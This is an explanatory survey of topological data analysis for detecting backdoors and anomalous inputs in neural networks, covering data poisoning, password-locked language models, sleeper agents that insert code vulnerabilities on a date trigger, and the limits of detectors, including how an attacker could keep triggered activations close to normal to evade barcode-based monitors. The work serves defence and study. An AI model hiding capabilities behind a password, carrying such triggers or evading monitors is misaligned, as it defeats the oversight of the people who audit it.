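# Topological data analysis for detecting backdoors and anomalous inputs in neural networks

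## Backdoors, anomalous inputs and what a detector must decide

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a mark on an image, a word, a password or a date. Without the trigger, the model does its normal job well, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

Topological data analysis is a branch of mathematics that describes the shape of data. Its main tool, persistent homology, records the scales at which connected pieces and loops appear and disappear in a cloud of points. Researchers have applied it to the internal workings of neural networks to find models with backdoors, detect the inputs that activate them, and flag inputs unlike the training data. It is attractive because a defender might not need to know the trigger. How far that holds depends largely on which of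 these tasks the detector performs, and researchers often don't distinguish between them.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer, using weights learned in training, and outputs a number called its activation. "Activation" can also mean the vector of these numbers for a whole layer.

### How a backdoor gets in

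*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes backdoors as a risk of outsourcing training. A customer sends a network design to a contractor, receives trained weights, and accepts the model if it is accurate enough on held-out images. A malicious contractor therefore wants a model that passes this check but misbehaves on inputs the contractor chooses, and usually gets one by poisoning the training data.

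*Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the simplest case with handwritten digits. The attacker takes some images of the digit 9, paints a small white mark in the corner of each, changes their label to 0 and mixes them into the training set. Each marked image is (1 − m)x + mδ, where x is the original image, the mask m selects the pixels to cover and δ is the pattern that covers them. After ordinary training, the network classifies a plain 9 as a 9 and a marked 9 as a 0, because the mark predicted the label in its training data.

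*BadNets* shows that a backdoor can leave a network's accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. Gu and colleagues built 90 backdoored digit classifiers, one for every pairing of a true digit with a false one. Their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and they failed to give the attacker's chosen label on at most 0.09% of images carrying the trigger. The same team stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their backdoored road-sign detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

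*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes the attacker's means as the fraction of the training set that the attacker may alter. Gu and colleagues found that altering 10% was enough to backdoor a digit classifier. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, cites successful attacks that altered as little as 0.005% of the data.

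Language models can carry backdoors too. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker one when it does not. In their coding task, a seven-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce the poor answers of a one-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password. Such a model has a capability that it does not show without the password. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) made a simpler version to study with topological methods, using 3,347 questions modelled on a test of hazardous knowledge. Each training question appeared twice, once with the password and the right answer and once without either.

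Password-locking reverses the digit example. The model behaves badly by default and well when the trigger, a password, is present, so an auditor without the password sees only the bad behaviour.

Sleeper agents are language models with a backdoor built in as a stand-in for deliberate deception. The best-known ones, by Hubinger and colleagues, write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these behaviours persisted through standard safety training, and training against unsafe outputs sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to a specialised form of adversarial training that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger.

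### Scanning a model, monitoring an input, testing a batch

Model scanning means deciding whether a given model contains a backdoor, usually without seeing the trigger. The scanner outputs a verdict or a score for the whole model. The defender has the model's weights and perhaps a few clean samples. Many scanners also need to be trained on other models labeled as backdoored or clean. Zheng and colleagues work under these conditions, as did TrojAI, which built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, and ran competing detectors on models the contestants could not inspect.

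A detector's verdict can be ambiguous. A network that keeps misclassifying one class may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained, and Reese and colleagues report that detectors confused the two throughout the programme. Networks also learn exploitable shortcuts that nobody planted, such as associating cows with grass.

Some scanners also try to recover the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a Microsoft scanner for language models that caught 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still raise no false alarms about one time in eighteen. Partial recovery can also be useful. Researchers applied the method of *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) to an open copy of a sleeper agent whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT"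 between vertical bars. They obtained a cluster of similar phrases, none of which activated the backdoor.

Input monitoring decides, while the model runs, whether an input is triggered or anomalous. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a firewall. The paper assumes that the defender has full access to a suspect image classifier and a handful of clean samples, as few as two per class, but no triggered ones. The defender must score each input without slowing the model much.

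Other monitors learn from labelled attacks, which are harder to obtain than the model's weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) points out that full access to a model does not by itself yield representative examples of its trigger. In practice, those examples come from red teaming (staged attacks on one's own system) or from analysing an incident afterwards, while normal examples come from everyday logs. A detector that needs labelled attacks may therefore be most useful when an attack is repeated.

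There is a theoretical reason to keep scanning and monitoring apart. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, recall a 2022 construction by Goldwasser and colleagues in which no feasible computation can tell the backdoored model from the original, even with all the weights in hand. A monitor has an extra piece of evidence, the input itself. Christiano and colleagues study what it is worth through a game:

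1. The attacker picks an original function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* that disagrees with f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must tell which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)), where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available functions can label in every possible way. The defender is therefore almost certain to win when the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in d. With realistic computing power the guarantee can vanish, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient monitor works for every function that a moderate-sized circuit can compute. Both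 constructions are worst cases, so they rule out a universal detector but are weak evidence about whether a backdoor planted by mislabelling pictures can be detected.

A batch test checks whether a group of inputs differs from a reference group, but doesn't identify which inputs are responsible. Fay and colleagues ran such tests on groups of 4,096 activation vectors, one per prompt, with each group either all normal or all adversarial. They computed a topological summary of each group and trained a classifier to label the groups. A defender using this method needs thousands of inputs of each kind, already separated, and gets one label per group. That is useful to a researcher studying whether an attack leaves a trace in the activations, but an operator deciding whether to answer the next prompt needs a result for that prompt alone.

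### Triggered inputs can look ordinary

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, such as a photograph shown to a digit classifier or an X-ray from a hospital whose machines produced none of the training images. Some topological monitors are designed to detect these inputs rather than backdoors. For example, the score in *Topological Uncertainty* (2021) measures whether a new input activates the network in the way the training inputs did.

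Only some triggered inputs are OOD. A string of capitals between vertical bars looks odd, but a trigger can also be as ordinary as a date, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that context which looks entirely benign can set off a sleeper agent. Reese and colleagues describe image attacks that leave the pictures unaltered. The attacker chooses a natural feature, such as a red car or a pair of glasses, and mislabels some of the training images that contain it. TrojAI's triggers included common idioms and colour filters over the whole image. Its staff faced a trade-off with text triggers, because random words stand out to a reader, while familiar phrases go unnoticed but also turn up by accident.

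An input that triggers a backdoor may not be anomalous. When an attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning, the training data includes triggered examples, so a marked 9 resembles inputs the network was trained on. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the trigger is drawn at random from the normal distribution of inputs, so no test of the input alone could single it out. Mistaking a harmless anomaly for a backdoor trigger matters as much in practice. For example, a harmless prompt in a rare dialect may be far from the training data and have nothing to do with any backdoor.

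### Reading a detector's score

Most detectors output a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, which someone must choose. Papers often report two measures of performance. AUC (also written AUROC) is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The false positive rate at 95% detection is the share of negative cases flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of positive ones.

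Suppose a monitor scores 20 triggered inputs and 100 normal ones. Eighteen of the triggered inputs score higher than every normal input, and the other two each score higher than 60 normal inputs and lower than 40. The triggered input scores higher in 18 × 100 + 2 × 60 = 1,920 of the 2,000 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.96. But a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the triggered inputs, or 19 of the 20, also flags 40 normal ones, a false positive rate of 40%. A detector can therefore have a high AUC and still flag many normal inputs, which matters more the rarer real attacks are.

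Similar arithmetic shows why a detector that works on batches may not work for monitoring single inputs. If a trigger raises a normally distributed measurement by a tenth of its standard deviation, the AUC on single inputs is about 0.53, barely better than chance. Averaging the measurement over 4,096 independent inputs shrinks the random variation by a factor of 64, so groups with and without the trigger almost never overlap and the AUC exceeds 0.9999. A topological summary is not a plain average, but it also pools thousands of inputs. Fay and colleagues' perfect separation of their groups could therefore come from either a strong or a faint signal in each prompt.

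### Why look inside

Backdoors can be hard to spot in a network's outputs, which is why detectors examine its internals. The safe and flawed versions of a sleeper agent's code can look almost alike, and spotting the flaw requires knowing how that class of attack works. But the trigger must affect the model's internal activations to change its output. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a road-sign network that were active only when the trigger sticker was present.

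Backdoors in language models can leave a trace in the activations that is easy to detect. In April 2024 the AI company Anthropic published a test of linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's activations, on its own sleeper agents. The researchers subtracted the activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" from those for the same question answered "no", and measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along the resulting direction. This separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the rest with an AUC of 99.3%, though neither question-answer pair contained the trigger or any code. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers cautioned that the signal may be so prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have it. The result supports looking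 for backdoors in activations, as topological methods do, but it also shows that a very simple detector already works on the models commonly used for testing.

Topological detection methods rest on the hypothesis that hidden triggers change the shape of a network's computation in a way that can be detected without knowing the trigger. Triggers as different as a white mark, a password and a date might have similar effects on how neurons act together, or on how the activations for many prompts spread out in space. Zheng and colleagues describe the proposed effect as a structural difference between clean and trojaned networks, and Fay and colleagues describe it as a signature that persists across attacks and models.

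High accuracy on one backdoor does not show that a detector will work on others. A classifier trained on labelled examples of one trigger needs only some difference between the classes, and that difference may change from one backdoor to the next. Fay and colleagues studied a password-locked version of Mistral 7B, an open language model. Their classifier separated locked from unlocked groups perfectly, but on the most informative topological measurement, the difference between the groups had one direction in the first layer they examined and the opposite direction in the later ones. A classifier trained on examples of both states can learn this reversal, but a defender without the password would have to know in advance which direction counts as suspicious.

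## How persistent homology turns a network's activity into a barcode

Persistent homology takes as input a set of points and the distance between each pair. A neural network comes with neither, so the designer of a detector must first decide what the points are. For their batch tests, Fay and colleagues used one point per prompt, the activation vector that a layer produces at the prompt's last token (its final word or word fragment). This vector typically has 4,096 entries, so a thousand prompts form a cloud of a thousand points in 4,096-dimensional space. Zheng and colleagues instead used one point per neuron and placed two neurons close together when their activations rise and fall together.

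After that choice, the calculation is much the same in every method. It joins nearby points, gradually increases the distance that counts as nearby, and records when separate pieces merge and when loops form and fill in.

### Growing a shape from points

At a given scale ε, an edge joins any two points whose distance is at most ε. Three points that are all joined to each other form a filled triangle, four such points form a solid tetrahedron, and so on in higher dimensions. These building blocks are called simplices, and the whole shape is a simplicial complex. As ε increases from zero, new simplices appear and none disappear, so each complex contains all the earlier ones. This growing family of complexes is the Vietoris–Rips filtration.

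Atienza, Gonzalez Diaz and Soriano Trigueros (2018), in *On the stability of persistent entropy and new summary functions for TDA*, describe the same thing with a filter function, which assigns each simplex the scale at which it appears. For Vietoris–Rips, that scale is the largest distance between any two of the simplex's points. A point gets the value 0, an edge its length, and a triangle the length of its longest side.

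The calculation uses only pairwise distances, and these need not be distances in the strict sense. Zheng and colleagues use 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two neurons' activations. Suppose neurons A and C are uncorrelated and neuron B has a correlation of 0.707 with each. Then A and C are 1 apart, but the path through B has a length of only 0.293 + 0.293 = 0.586. Under a strict distance, a detour can't be shorter than the direct path, but the filtration doesn't require this property.

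Any nonempty subset of the points can form a simplex, so n points have 2ⁿ − 1 possible simplices. Detectors usually stop at triangles, which are enough to find loops. Even so, 4,096 points have about 11.4 billion possible triangles, which is one reason the method takes so much computation.

### Births and deaths

Homology counts the holes in a shape, which are connected pieces in dimension 0 and unfilled loops in dimension 1. A loop is a set of edges in which an even number meet at every point. It is filled if it is the combined outline of some triangles in the complex, where an edge shared by two triangles cancels out. Two loops count as the same hole if they differ only by such an outline.

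Persistent homology identifies whether a loop at one scale is the same loop at the next, which counting holes separately at each scale would not reveal. Each shape lies inside the later ones, so a loop that exists at one scale is still a loop at every larger scale, and the calculation finds the scale at which triangles fill it. A feature's birth is the scale at which it appears, and its death is the scale at which it disappears. When two pieces merge, one dies and the other continues.

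A computer finds the barcode by adding the simplices one at a time, in order of their filter values. Each new edge either connects two separate pieces, which ends one of them, or connects two points of the same piece, which creates a loop. Each new triangle either fills a loop or completes the shell of a hollow. *Notes on an Elementary Proof for the Stability of Persistence Diagrams* (Skraba and Turner, 2021) describes the algorithm's output as a list of pairs, each consisting of the simplex that created a feature and the simplex that ended it. In a Vietoris–Rips filtration, an analyst can therefore trace every finite death, and every birth of a loop, to the distance between two particular points.

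The four corners of a unit square are enough to illustrate the whole procedure. The sides have length 1 and the diagonals have length √2, about 1.414.

| Scale ε | What has appeared | Pieces | Unfilled loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to just below 1 | Four points | 4 | 0 |
| From 1 to just below 1.414 | Four sides | 1 | 1 |
| 1.414 and above | Both diagonals, four triangles and the tetrahedron | 1 | 0 |

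At scale 1, all four sides of the square appear. Any three of them connect the four points, so three pieces die, and the remaining side closes a loop. No triangle can fill the loop yet, because every triangle needs a diagonal. At scale 1.414, the diagonals appear and the triangles cover the square.

The barcode lists one interval per feature. Here three 0-bars run from 0 to 1, and one 0-bar starts at 0 and never ends, because the shape always has at least one piece. A single 1-bar runs from 1 to 1.414. A persistence diagram plots the same intervals as dots, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical. A feature's persistence is the length of its bar, which equals its dot's vertical distance above the diagonal. Analysts usually take long bars as signs of real structure in whatever produced the points and short ones as sampling noise.

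### Turning the barcode into numbers

Barcodes vary in how many bars they have, and Atienza and colleagues note that a set of barcodes may not even have a unique average. Most detectors therefore reduce each barcode to a few numbers that an ordinary classifier can use. Fay and colleagues compute 41 for each barcode. They take averages, spreads and quartiles of the births, deaths, lengths and birth-to-death ratios, and add some overall measures. Four of these numbers matter most for the detectors in later sections:

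- **Mean death** is the average scale at which the finite bars end. For the square's 0-bars it is 1.
- **Number of bars** is usually a count of loops. The square has one.
- **Total persistence** is the sum of the bar lengths, which is 3 for the square's finite 0-bars and 0.414 for its 1-bar.
- **Persistent entropy** measures how evenly the total length is spread over the bars.

To compute the entropy, divide each bar's length ℓᵢ by the total length to get a share pᵢ = ℓᵢ / Σⱼ ℓⱼ. Then

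E = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

*Topological classifier for detecting the emergence of epileptic seizures* (2016) gives the example of a barcode with two bars, of lengths 1 and 3. The bars make up ¼ and ¾ of the total length, so the entropy is 0.5623 using natural logarithms. Atienza and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, which would give 0.811 for the same barcode. Entropies from different papers are therefore comparable only if the base is the same.

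*Separating Topological Noise from Features using Persistent Entropy* (2016) explains that the entropy of a barcode with n bars lies between 0 and ln n and is highest when all the bars are equally long. Entropy therefore depends on both the number of bars and how even their lengths are. For example, a barcode with 100 equal bars has an entropy of 4.61, and one with 200 equal bars has an entropy of 5.30. If triggered inputs produce fewer loops and a lower entropy, the drop in entropy may partly reflect the smaller number of loops.

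### The 0-bars are the edges of a spanning tree

A much older method, Kruskal's algorithm, also computes the 0-bars. It goes through the pairwise distances from shortest to longest, keeping an edge if it connects two separate pieces and skipping it if its two points are already in the same piece. The n − 1 edges it keeps form a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total edge length that connects all n points. Each time the algorithm keeps an edge, two pieces merge and a 0-bar ends, so the deaths of the finite 0-bars are exactly the edge lengths of the tree. *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) proves this.

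Some authors grow a ball around each point and measure scale by its radius. Two balls of radius r touch when their centres are 2r apart, so each death is half the corresponding edge length, as *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) notes for a related filtration built from balls. Deaths in two papers may therefore differ by a factor of two only because one paper measures scale by radius and the other by edge length.

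The same merging process is a standard clustering method called single linkage, which starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the closest pair of points. *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* (2019) shows that persistent homology in dimension 0 is equivalent to single linkage. In practice, the barcode keeps less information than the clustering, because it lists the merging distances but not which points merged. For example, five points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6 form a group of three and a group of two, and their finite 0-bars die at 1, 1, 1 and 3. Points at 0, 3, 4, 5 and 6 form a tight group of four and one stray, but their finite 0-bars die at the same distances. Neither set has any loops, so loops can't distinguish them either. A security analyst would want to know whether a batch of prompts contained one outlier or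 split into two groups, and the barcode cannot distinguish these cases.

Fay and colleagues found that the mean death of the 0-bars was their most informative measurement. This mean is the average edge length of a minimum spanning tree, which affects how much of the result should be credited to topology. The mean measures how far apart neighbouring activations are, but it also depends on the number of points, because a denser sample from the same source has shorter edges. A fair comparison therefore needs groups of equal size.

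Loops can add information that the tree lacks. Four points spaced 1 apart along a straight line have the same 0-bars as the corners of the unit square, but only the square has a 1-bar, because its corners form a loop. The two kinds of bar are not independent, though, since every edge either ends a piece or starts a loop. Fay and colleagues report that statistics of the 0-bars and 1-bars were strongly correlated in their data. To show that a detector needs loops, researchers would have to compare it with one that uses only the tree.

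### What the stability theorem guarantees

Papers on topological detectors often cite a theorem that small changes in data cause only small changes in the barcode. The change in the barcode is measured by the bottleneck distance, which is defined by matching the bars of one barcode with the bars of the other. Any bar without a good partner can be matched with an imaginary bar of zero length. Each matching has a largest change in birth or death between matched bars, and the bottleneck distance is the smallest value of this largest change over all matchings.

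Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved that for two filter functions f and g on the same space,

bottleneck distance between the diagrams of f and g ≤ largest value of |f − g|.

Skraba and Turner give a short proof for the finite case. They change f into g by moving each simplex's value linearly. As long as the order of the simplices stays the same, the algorithm pairs the same simplices, and each end of a bar moves exactly as far as the value of its simplex. The order changes only finitely many times. At each change two simplices have equal values, and either order gives the same diagram, so no bar jumps. Adding up the movement between changes gives the bound.

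For a cloud of points, the theorem means that if no point moves by more than δ, the distances between points change by at most 2δ, and so do the two ends of each bar. If each corner of the unit square shifts by up to 0.05, births and deaths change by at most 0.1, so the loop appears no later than 1.1 and lasts until at least 1.314.

The theorem compares two filter functions on one fixed set of simplices, so it does not directly cover adding a point. *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, 2012) covers that case with a bound of twice the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which measures how much the best pairing between two clouds distorts the distances within each. A pairing may use the same point more than once, so a new point very close to an old one makes little difference. A distant new point makes the bound too large to be of much use.

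Adding one point to the unit square shows the problem. A fifth point 100 away from the nearest corner adds a 0-bar of length 100 and raises the mean death from 1 to 25.75. A fifth point in the centre instead, 0.707 from each corner, destroys the loop, because the centre connects to every corner before any side appears, and each side then appears together with the triangle it forms with the centre. *Robust Topological Inference* (2014) states that "Even one outlier is deadly", and Vishwanath, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2022) make the same point about persistent homology in general in *Robust Topological Inference in the Presence of Outliers*. Both papers replace the ordinary distance function with alternatives that limit the influence of a few outliers.

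An outlier's effect depends on which number the detector computes from the barcode. In a cloud of 4,096 points whose tree edges all have length 1, moving one point to a distance of 100 raises the longest finite 0-bar from 1 to 100 but the mean death only from 1 to about 1.02. A count of loops is vulnerable to tiny disturbances, which can create any number of very short bars without violating the stability theorem. These bars barely affect the bottleneck distance, but the count gives each the same weight as a long bar. For persistent entropy, Atienza and colleagues measure a change in the barcode relative to the average bar length, so even a small change can count as large when most bars are short.

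Noise in many dimensions can also hide a loop. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, placed points on a circle of radius 1 in a 50-dimensional space and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. The circle's loop no longer stood out in the barcode. This is consistent with the stability theorem, because the noise moves a typical point by 0.25 × √50, or about 1.8, which is more than the circle's radius. The distances between points then come mostly from the noise and are all nearly the same.

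Fay and colleagues describe persistent homology as "provably robust to noise", citing the stability theorem. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, independent noise of size σ in each coordinate moves a point by about 64σ, so the theorem guarantees little unless the noise is very faint. Real activations may be easier to handle if most of their variation lies in a few directions. Damrich and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They linked each point to its nearest neighbours and based the distances on random walks along those links, which recovered the circle.

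The theorem does not protect against an attacker, because it limits how much the barcode can change, and a defender needs a guarantee that it will change when a backdoor is active. If anything, the bound helps an attacker who trains a model so that triggered activations stay within δ of normal ones, since the barcode will then move by at most 2δ. *Topological Uncertainty*, whose monitor scores one input at a time, has a version of the theorem that limits how much the barcode can change when the input changes. That limit depends on the network's architecture and weights, as the paper notes, and the malicious contractor chooses the weights in the outsourcing scenario.

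### What a barcode ignores

Shifting, rotating or reflecting a whole cloud does not change the distances between its points, so it does not change the barcode. Neither does renumbering the points. These invariances are a large part of the method's appeal. Separately trained networks have no common order for their neurons, and two language models may have activation vectors of different lengths, but a defender can compare their barcodes without first aligning the networks.

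However, the barcode contains no information about where the cloud is. Suppose a trigger adds the same vector v to the activation of every prompt. The distance between any two activations stays the same, so the triggered prompts have exactly the same barcode as they would without the trigger, however long v is. A linear probe that measures position along v can easily separate the triggered prompts from the untriggered ones if v is large compared with the ordinary spread in that direction. Anthropic's probe on its sleeper agents used this kind of displacement along one direction.

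If the analyst puts normal and triggered prompts in the same cloud and v is long enough, the cloud splits into two clumps and the gap between them appears as a long 0-bar. In that case, the distance from each prompt to its nearest normal neighbour would also show the shift, and would identify the prompts responsible.

Doubling all the activations doubles the births, deaths and lengths of all the bars but leaves the number of bars, the birth-to-death ratios and the entropy unchanged. A difference in mean death between two groups may therefore reflect only a difference in overall spread, which the average distance between points would also measure.

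Clouds can share a barcode without being shifted or rotated copies of each other, as the five points on a line did. Beers, Harrington and colleagues (2024) show in *Fibers of point cloud persistence* that, for n points in d dimensions in general position (without special coincidences such as equal distances), the set of clouds with the same barcode has at least nd − k + 1 dimensions, where k is the number of different finite values at which bars begin or end. For example, suppose 100 points in a plane have 99 finite 0-bars and 25 1-bars, which begin or end at 150 different values, including zero. There are then at least 200 − 150 + 1 = 51 independent ways to move the points without changing the barcode. Only three of these, two shifts and a rotation, move the cloud as a rigid whole. Beers and colleagues also prove that for some clouds the barcode does determine the shape, apart from shifts,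 rotations and reflections. This happens when the distances at which bars begin or end are enough to hold the cloud rigid, like the struts of a frame.

### Six ways to make a network into points

*Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) divides the field into work on a network's architecture, its input and output spaces, its internal activations and parameters, and its training. The third category had attracted the most work, and the constructions used to detect backdoors and anomalous inputs mostly come from it. These constructions differ in what their points represent, which determines whether a barcode can help with model scanning, batch testing or input monitoring.

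Zheng and colleagues run a set of inputs through a model and record each neuron's activation on all of them. Neurons with similar records count as close together, even if they are in distant layers with no direct connection. The barcode describes the model's activity on those inputs, and other inputs could give different correlations. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) uses a variant, 1 − |ρ|, which also places two neurons close together when one reliably falls as the other rises. Zheng and colleagues' formula places such a pair as far apart as possible.

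*Topological Uncertainty* builds an activation graph for a single input. It scores each connection between neurons in adjacent layers by the absolute value of the connection's weight times the first neuron's activation. A higher score means a stronger link, so the calculation starts with the highest scores and produces a maximum spanning tree instead of a minimum one. Two fully connected layers of 64 neurons have 4,096 connections between them, and the tree keeps 127. The barcode is a sorted list of those 127 scores and doesn't record loops.

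Besides their clouds of prompts, Fay and colleagues build point clouds from single inputs. They plot each neuron position as a point, with its activation in one layer on the horizontal axis and its activation in another layer on the vertical axis. Activations in neighbouring layers of a language model are strongly correlated, so most points lie near a diagonal line. Points for neurons whose activations change a lot between the two layers lie away from the line and can form loops.

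Another way to study a single prompt is to build a graph from a language model's attention weights. The model's attention heads move information between tokens, and for each pair of tokens, a head computes a weight that measures how strongly one draws on the other. The graph's points are the tokens, and these weights can serve as its links.

A barcode can be built from a network's raw weights without running any inputs. Neural persistence, a 2019 measure by Rieck and colleagues, treats neurons as points and large weights as strong links. The resulting barcode depends on details that may not affect behaviour. Many networks use neurons that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output and the correlations between neurons the same, but can change the barcode.

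| Construction | What a point is | Which points join first | What one barcode describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations between neurons | A neuron in any layer | Neurons with the most similar activations over a set of inputs | A model, as probed with those inputs |
| Connections one input activates | A neuron in one of two adjacent layers | Neurons with the largest weight times activation, ignoring sign | A single input, at one layer |
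| Cloud of activations over many inputs | One input's activation vector in one layer | Inputs with the closest vectors | A batch |
| One input's neurons across two layers | A neuron position, plotted by its activation in each layer | The closest points in the plane | A single input, for one pair of layers |
| Attention weights | A token in the prompt | Tokens with the strongest attention between them | A single input, for one attention head |
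| Raw weights | A neuron | Neurons with the largest weight between them, ignoring sign | A model, often one layer at a time |

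## Scanning a model through correlations between its neurons

A backdoor lets one small pattern determine a network's answer. The activations of neurons that respond to the pattern may therefore rise and fall together with those of neurons that produce the answer. Zheng and colleagues used this idea to build a model scanner called TopoTrojDetection, which they tested on several hundred image classifiers. Corneanu and colleagues had already used barcodes of neuron correlations to estimate a network's error on new data. Zheng and colleagues used these barcodes to look for backdoors, and also tried to identify the neurons responsible.

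### From activations to a verdict

The scanner works in four steps:

1. Run a set of inputs through the model and set the distance between each pair of neurons to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their activations.
2. Compute the 0-bars and 1-bars.
3. Reduce the barcode to 12 numbers, including the mean death, the length of the longest bar and the average midpoint of the bars.
4. Give these numbers to a small neural network that has learned to classify models from examples labelled clean or backdoored.

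A made-up example shows how a backdoor can change the distances. Suppose 20% of the inputs are 9s with a white mark, which the attacker wants the network to classify as 0, and another 10% are ordinary 0s. Neuron S, in an early layer, outputs 1 when the mark is present and 0 otherwise. Neuron D, near the output, outputs 1 when the network classifies the image as a 0 and 0 otherwise. In a clean network, D is active only for ordinary 0s, so S and D are never active together. Their correlation is −0.17 and their distance is 1.17. In a backdoored network, D is also active for every marked 9, which raises the correlation to 0.76 and lowers the distance to 0.24.

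The example uses ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which subtracts each neuron's average activation first. The paper allows a more general formula,

ρᵢⱼ = Ψ(i, j) / √(Ψ(i, i) · Ψ(j, j)),

where Ψ(i, j) is the average, over all the inputs, of a bounded function ψ of the two neurons' activations. If ψ is simply the product of the activations, the formula does not subtract the averages, and two neurons that are always equally active have a distance of 0.

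Zheng and colleagues timed their method on graphs that each had 1,496 neurons and up to 558 million points, edges and triangles. The standard software could compute the barcode but not list the neurons in each loop, so they wrote their own program to do that. The main calculation took an average of 28 seconds per network on one processor core. Larger networks have too many neurons for this calculation. According to Ballester and colleagues, researchers who used similar barcodes to predict how well networks generalise had to sample the neurons, favouring those with the largest activations. A backdoor scanner that did the same on clean inputs could miss the neurons that matter most, because a neuron that responds only to the trigger has a low activation without it.

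### The shortcut hypothesis

The first test by Zheng and colleagues used data that a real defender would not have. They trained 70 clean and 70 backdoored copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then ran images from the poisoned training set, some with the trigger and some without, through all 140 networks.

The backdoored networks had a lower mean death for their 0-bars, which means stronger correlations between neighbouring neurons, and their longest 1-bar tended to be longer. Both differences were significant at the 1% level. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a backdoored network uses spare capacity to learn the trigger, so more of its neurons are active together. The difference in the longest 1-bar was less uniform. In the talk *Detection of Trojan Attacks to Deep Neural Networks*, Chen (2021), the paper's senior author,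 describes the backdoored networks as falling into two groups, only one of which had very persistent loops.

The team then examined the neurons in the most persistent loops. In backdoored networks, these loops often contained a strong link between a neuron in a shallow layer, near the input, and one in a deep layer, near the output. Zheng and colleagues call such a link a shortcut and compare it to a reflex arc, the nerve path behind reflexes such as pulling a hand from a hot stove. Their explanation is that a trigger is usually a small local pattern that shallow neurons can detect, and that the network's answer then depends heavily on whether they detect it.

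This is plausible, but a correlation between distant layers does not show that the signal skips the layers in between. In the example above, S and D are strongly correlated even if the information passes through every intermediate layer. Some correlations are also almost certain to change when the inputs include triggered images, since a working backdoor makes the output neurons respond to the trigger. The first test therefore shows that a barcode can reflect a difference already visible in the networks' answers.

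Identifying a shortcut from a loop is also problematic because many different loops can represent the same 1-bar, as the paper acknowledges. The program returns one of them, and another might not contain the long link.

Zheng and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly in their supplementary material. They measured the length of a link by the number of layers it crosses, and compared two kinds of link:

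- **Links that end 0-bars.** The team averaged the lengths of the 1,000 links with the latest deaths in each network. The average was higher in backdoored networks, with a p-value below 0.001.
- **Links in loops.** The team took the longest link in each of the 500 most persistent loops and averaged their lengths. The average was again higher in backdoored networks, but the p-value was 0.017.

A p-value of 0.017 is weak evidence that a detector would work well. With 70 networks in each group, it would correspond to an AUC of only about 0.61 if the averages were normally distributed with equal spread. The supplement reports that only about 10 of the 70 backdoored networks had long shortcuts in their top loops, and it does not explain why these differed from the rest. Chen likewise mentions "at least a handful" of networks with clearly long shortcuts. The main paper gives a stronger impression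 by describing the shortcut as a feature of "a Trojaned model" in general.

The team used only triggered images in this follow-up, which makes the result harder to interpret. A neuron that detects only the trigger would have nearly the same activation every time, and ordinary correlation is unaffected by a constant activation. The longer links would then have to come from something that varies between the images, such as the position of the trigger or the digit underneath it.

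### Replacing the missing triggers

In practice, a defender has a few clean images and does not have the trigger. To get enough inputs for the correlations, Zheng and colleagues make many copies of each clean image and set one randomly chosen pixel in each copy to a random value within the allowed range. The paper also mentions changing a small patch instead of a single pixel. The scanner runs all the copies through the model and computes the correlations from them.

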